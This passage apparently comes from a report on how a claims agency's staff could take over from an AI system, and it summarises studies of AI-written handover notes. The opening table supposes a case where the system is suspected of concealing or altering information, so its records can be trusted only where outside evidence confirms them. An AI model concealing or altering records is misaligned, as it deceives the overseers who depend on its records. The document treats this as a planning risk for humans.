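| Why people take over | Can newcomers ask the system questions? | How far can they rely on its records? |
|---|---|---|
| A court rules that only people may decide claims | Probably, if the ruling allows advice | As far as past checks support them |
| The supplier withdraws the model | No, unless another model can use the same records | The same, if the agency kept its own copies |
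| The system makes serious mistakes | Yes, on subjects that the mistakes did not affect | Only after checking a sample |
| The agency suspects that the system concealed or altered information | No | Only where outside evidence confirms them |

The court ruling is the easiest case, and an agency could plan for it as it would for an ordinary retirement, with months of overlap. After a withdrawal, another company's model might take over the tutoring. In the last case, the office loses its tutor and much of its archive on the same day and is left with the original documents and six people. An agency that prepares only for the first two cases could be unprepared when the system itself is the problem.

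### Tests of AI-written handover notes

Researchers have begun to test whether a new AI agent can resume work from another agent's notes. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an AI agent at up to three points in each of 75 programming tasks and passed the unfinished work to a successor. They ran each of the 181 handovers in four ways, with three different models as the successor. The successor received either the files alone or the same files plus one of three records: the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed headings for what had changed, what the agent had tested and what remained uncertain.

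| Successor model | Solved with files only | With the full log | With a summary | With a structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The notes mainly saved effort. They cut the typical number of steps by 20% to 46%, and the full log cut it by more than half. But the notes clearly increased the number of tasks solved for only one of the three models. In 61 of the 181 handovers, the first agent had already solved the task and the successor only had to avoid spoiling it. Where the work was incomplete, successors with the files alone finished 14% to 24% of the tasks, and those with the best form of handover still finished only 24% to 28%. KC and Budathoki also warn that notes can do harm if they omit important evidence or if the successor trusts them too much.

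The full log worked best for AI agents, but people might find it less useful. The opening material and a typical log totaled 87,000 characters, about an hour's reading for one task. An examiner with 24 minutes per claim would need the note instead.

Hunt and colleagues tested what a note has to contain. They simulated an agent moving database tables, stopped it, and had it resume from a note it had written for a reader who had not seen its earlier work. It then had to report four facts, including how many tables it had moved. It succeeded in all 20 runs when stopped after 10 tables, in 15 when stopped after 50, and in one when stopped after 200. Most of the failed notes were accurate but left out the number of tables moved. When the researchers told the agent in advance which four facts the reader would need, it succeeded every time.

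This was a small pilot with one model, run by researchers at a company that sells such a system. A claim also involves more than four short facts. Still, desk manuals have the same failure, because their writers leave out what they do not realise the reader will need. The omission is easy to fix if somebody knows what to ask for. The claims office could draw up its list by watching newcomers try to finish half-decided claims and noting what they had to look up.

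There is less evidence about human readers. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 1,600 emergency patients to compare AI-written notes with doctors' own. Reviewers gave the AI notes 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, against 4.36 and 4.50 for the doctors' notes. They found no critical safety risks, but they only rated the notes and did not use them to treat patients.

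Intercom's Fin, an AI customer service agent, can already give the employee who takes over a conversation a summary of what it tried. Microsoft and Salesforce sell tools that pass on the conversation's history. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) notes that the documentation for Fin and Microsoft's tool does not describe testing whether the employee understands what they receive, and that Salesforce's does not establish it either. No published trial appears to have measured how much of a job newcomers can do from an AI system's notes.
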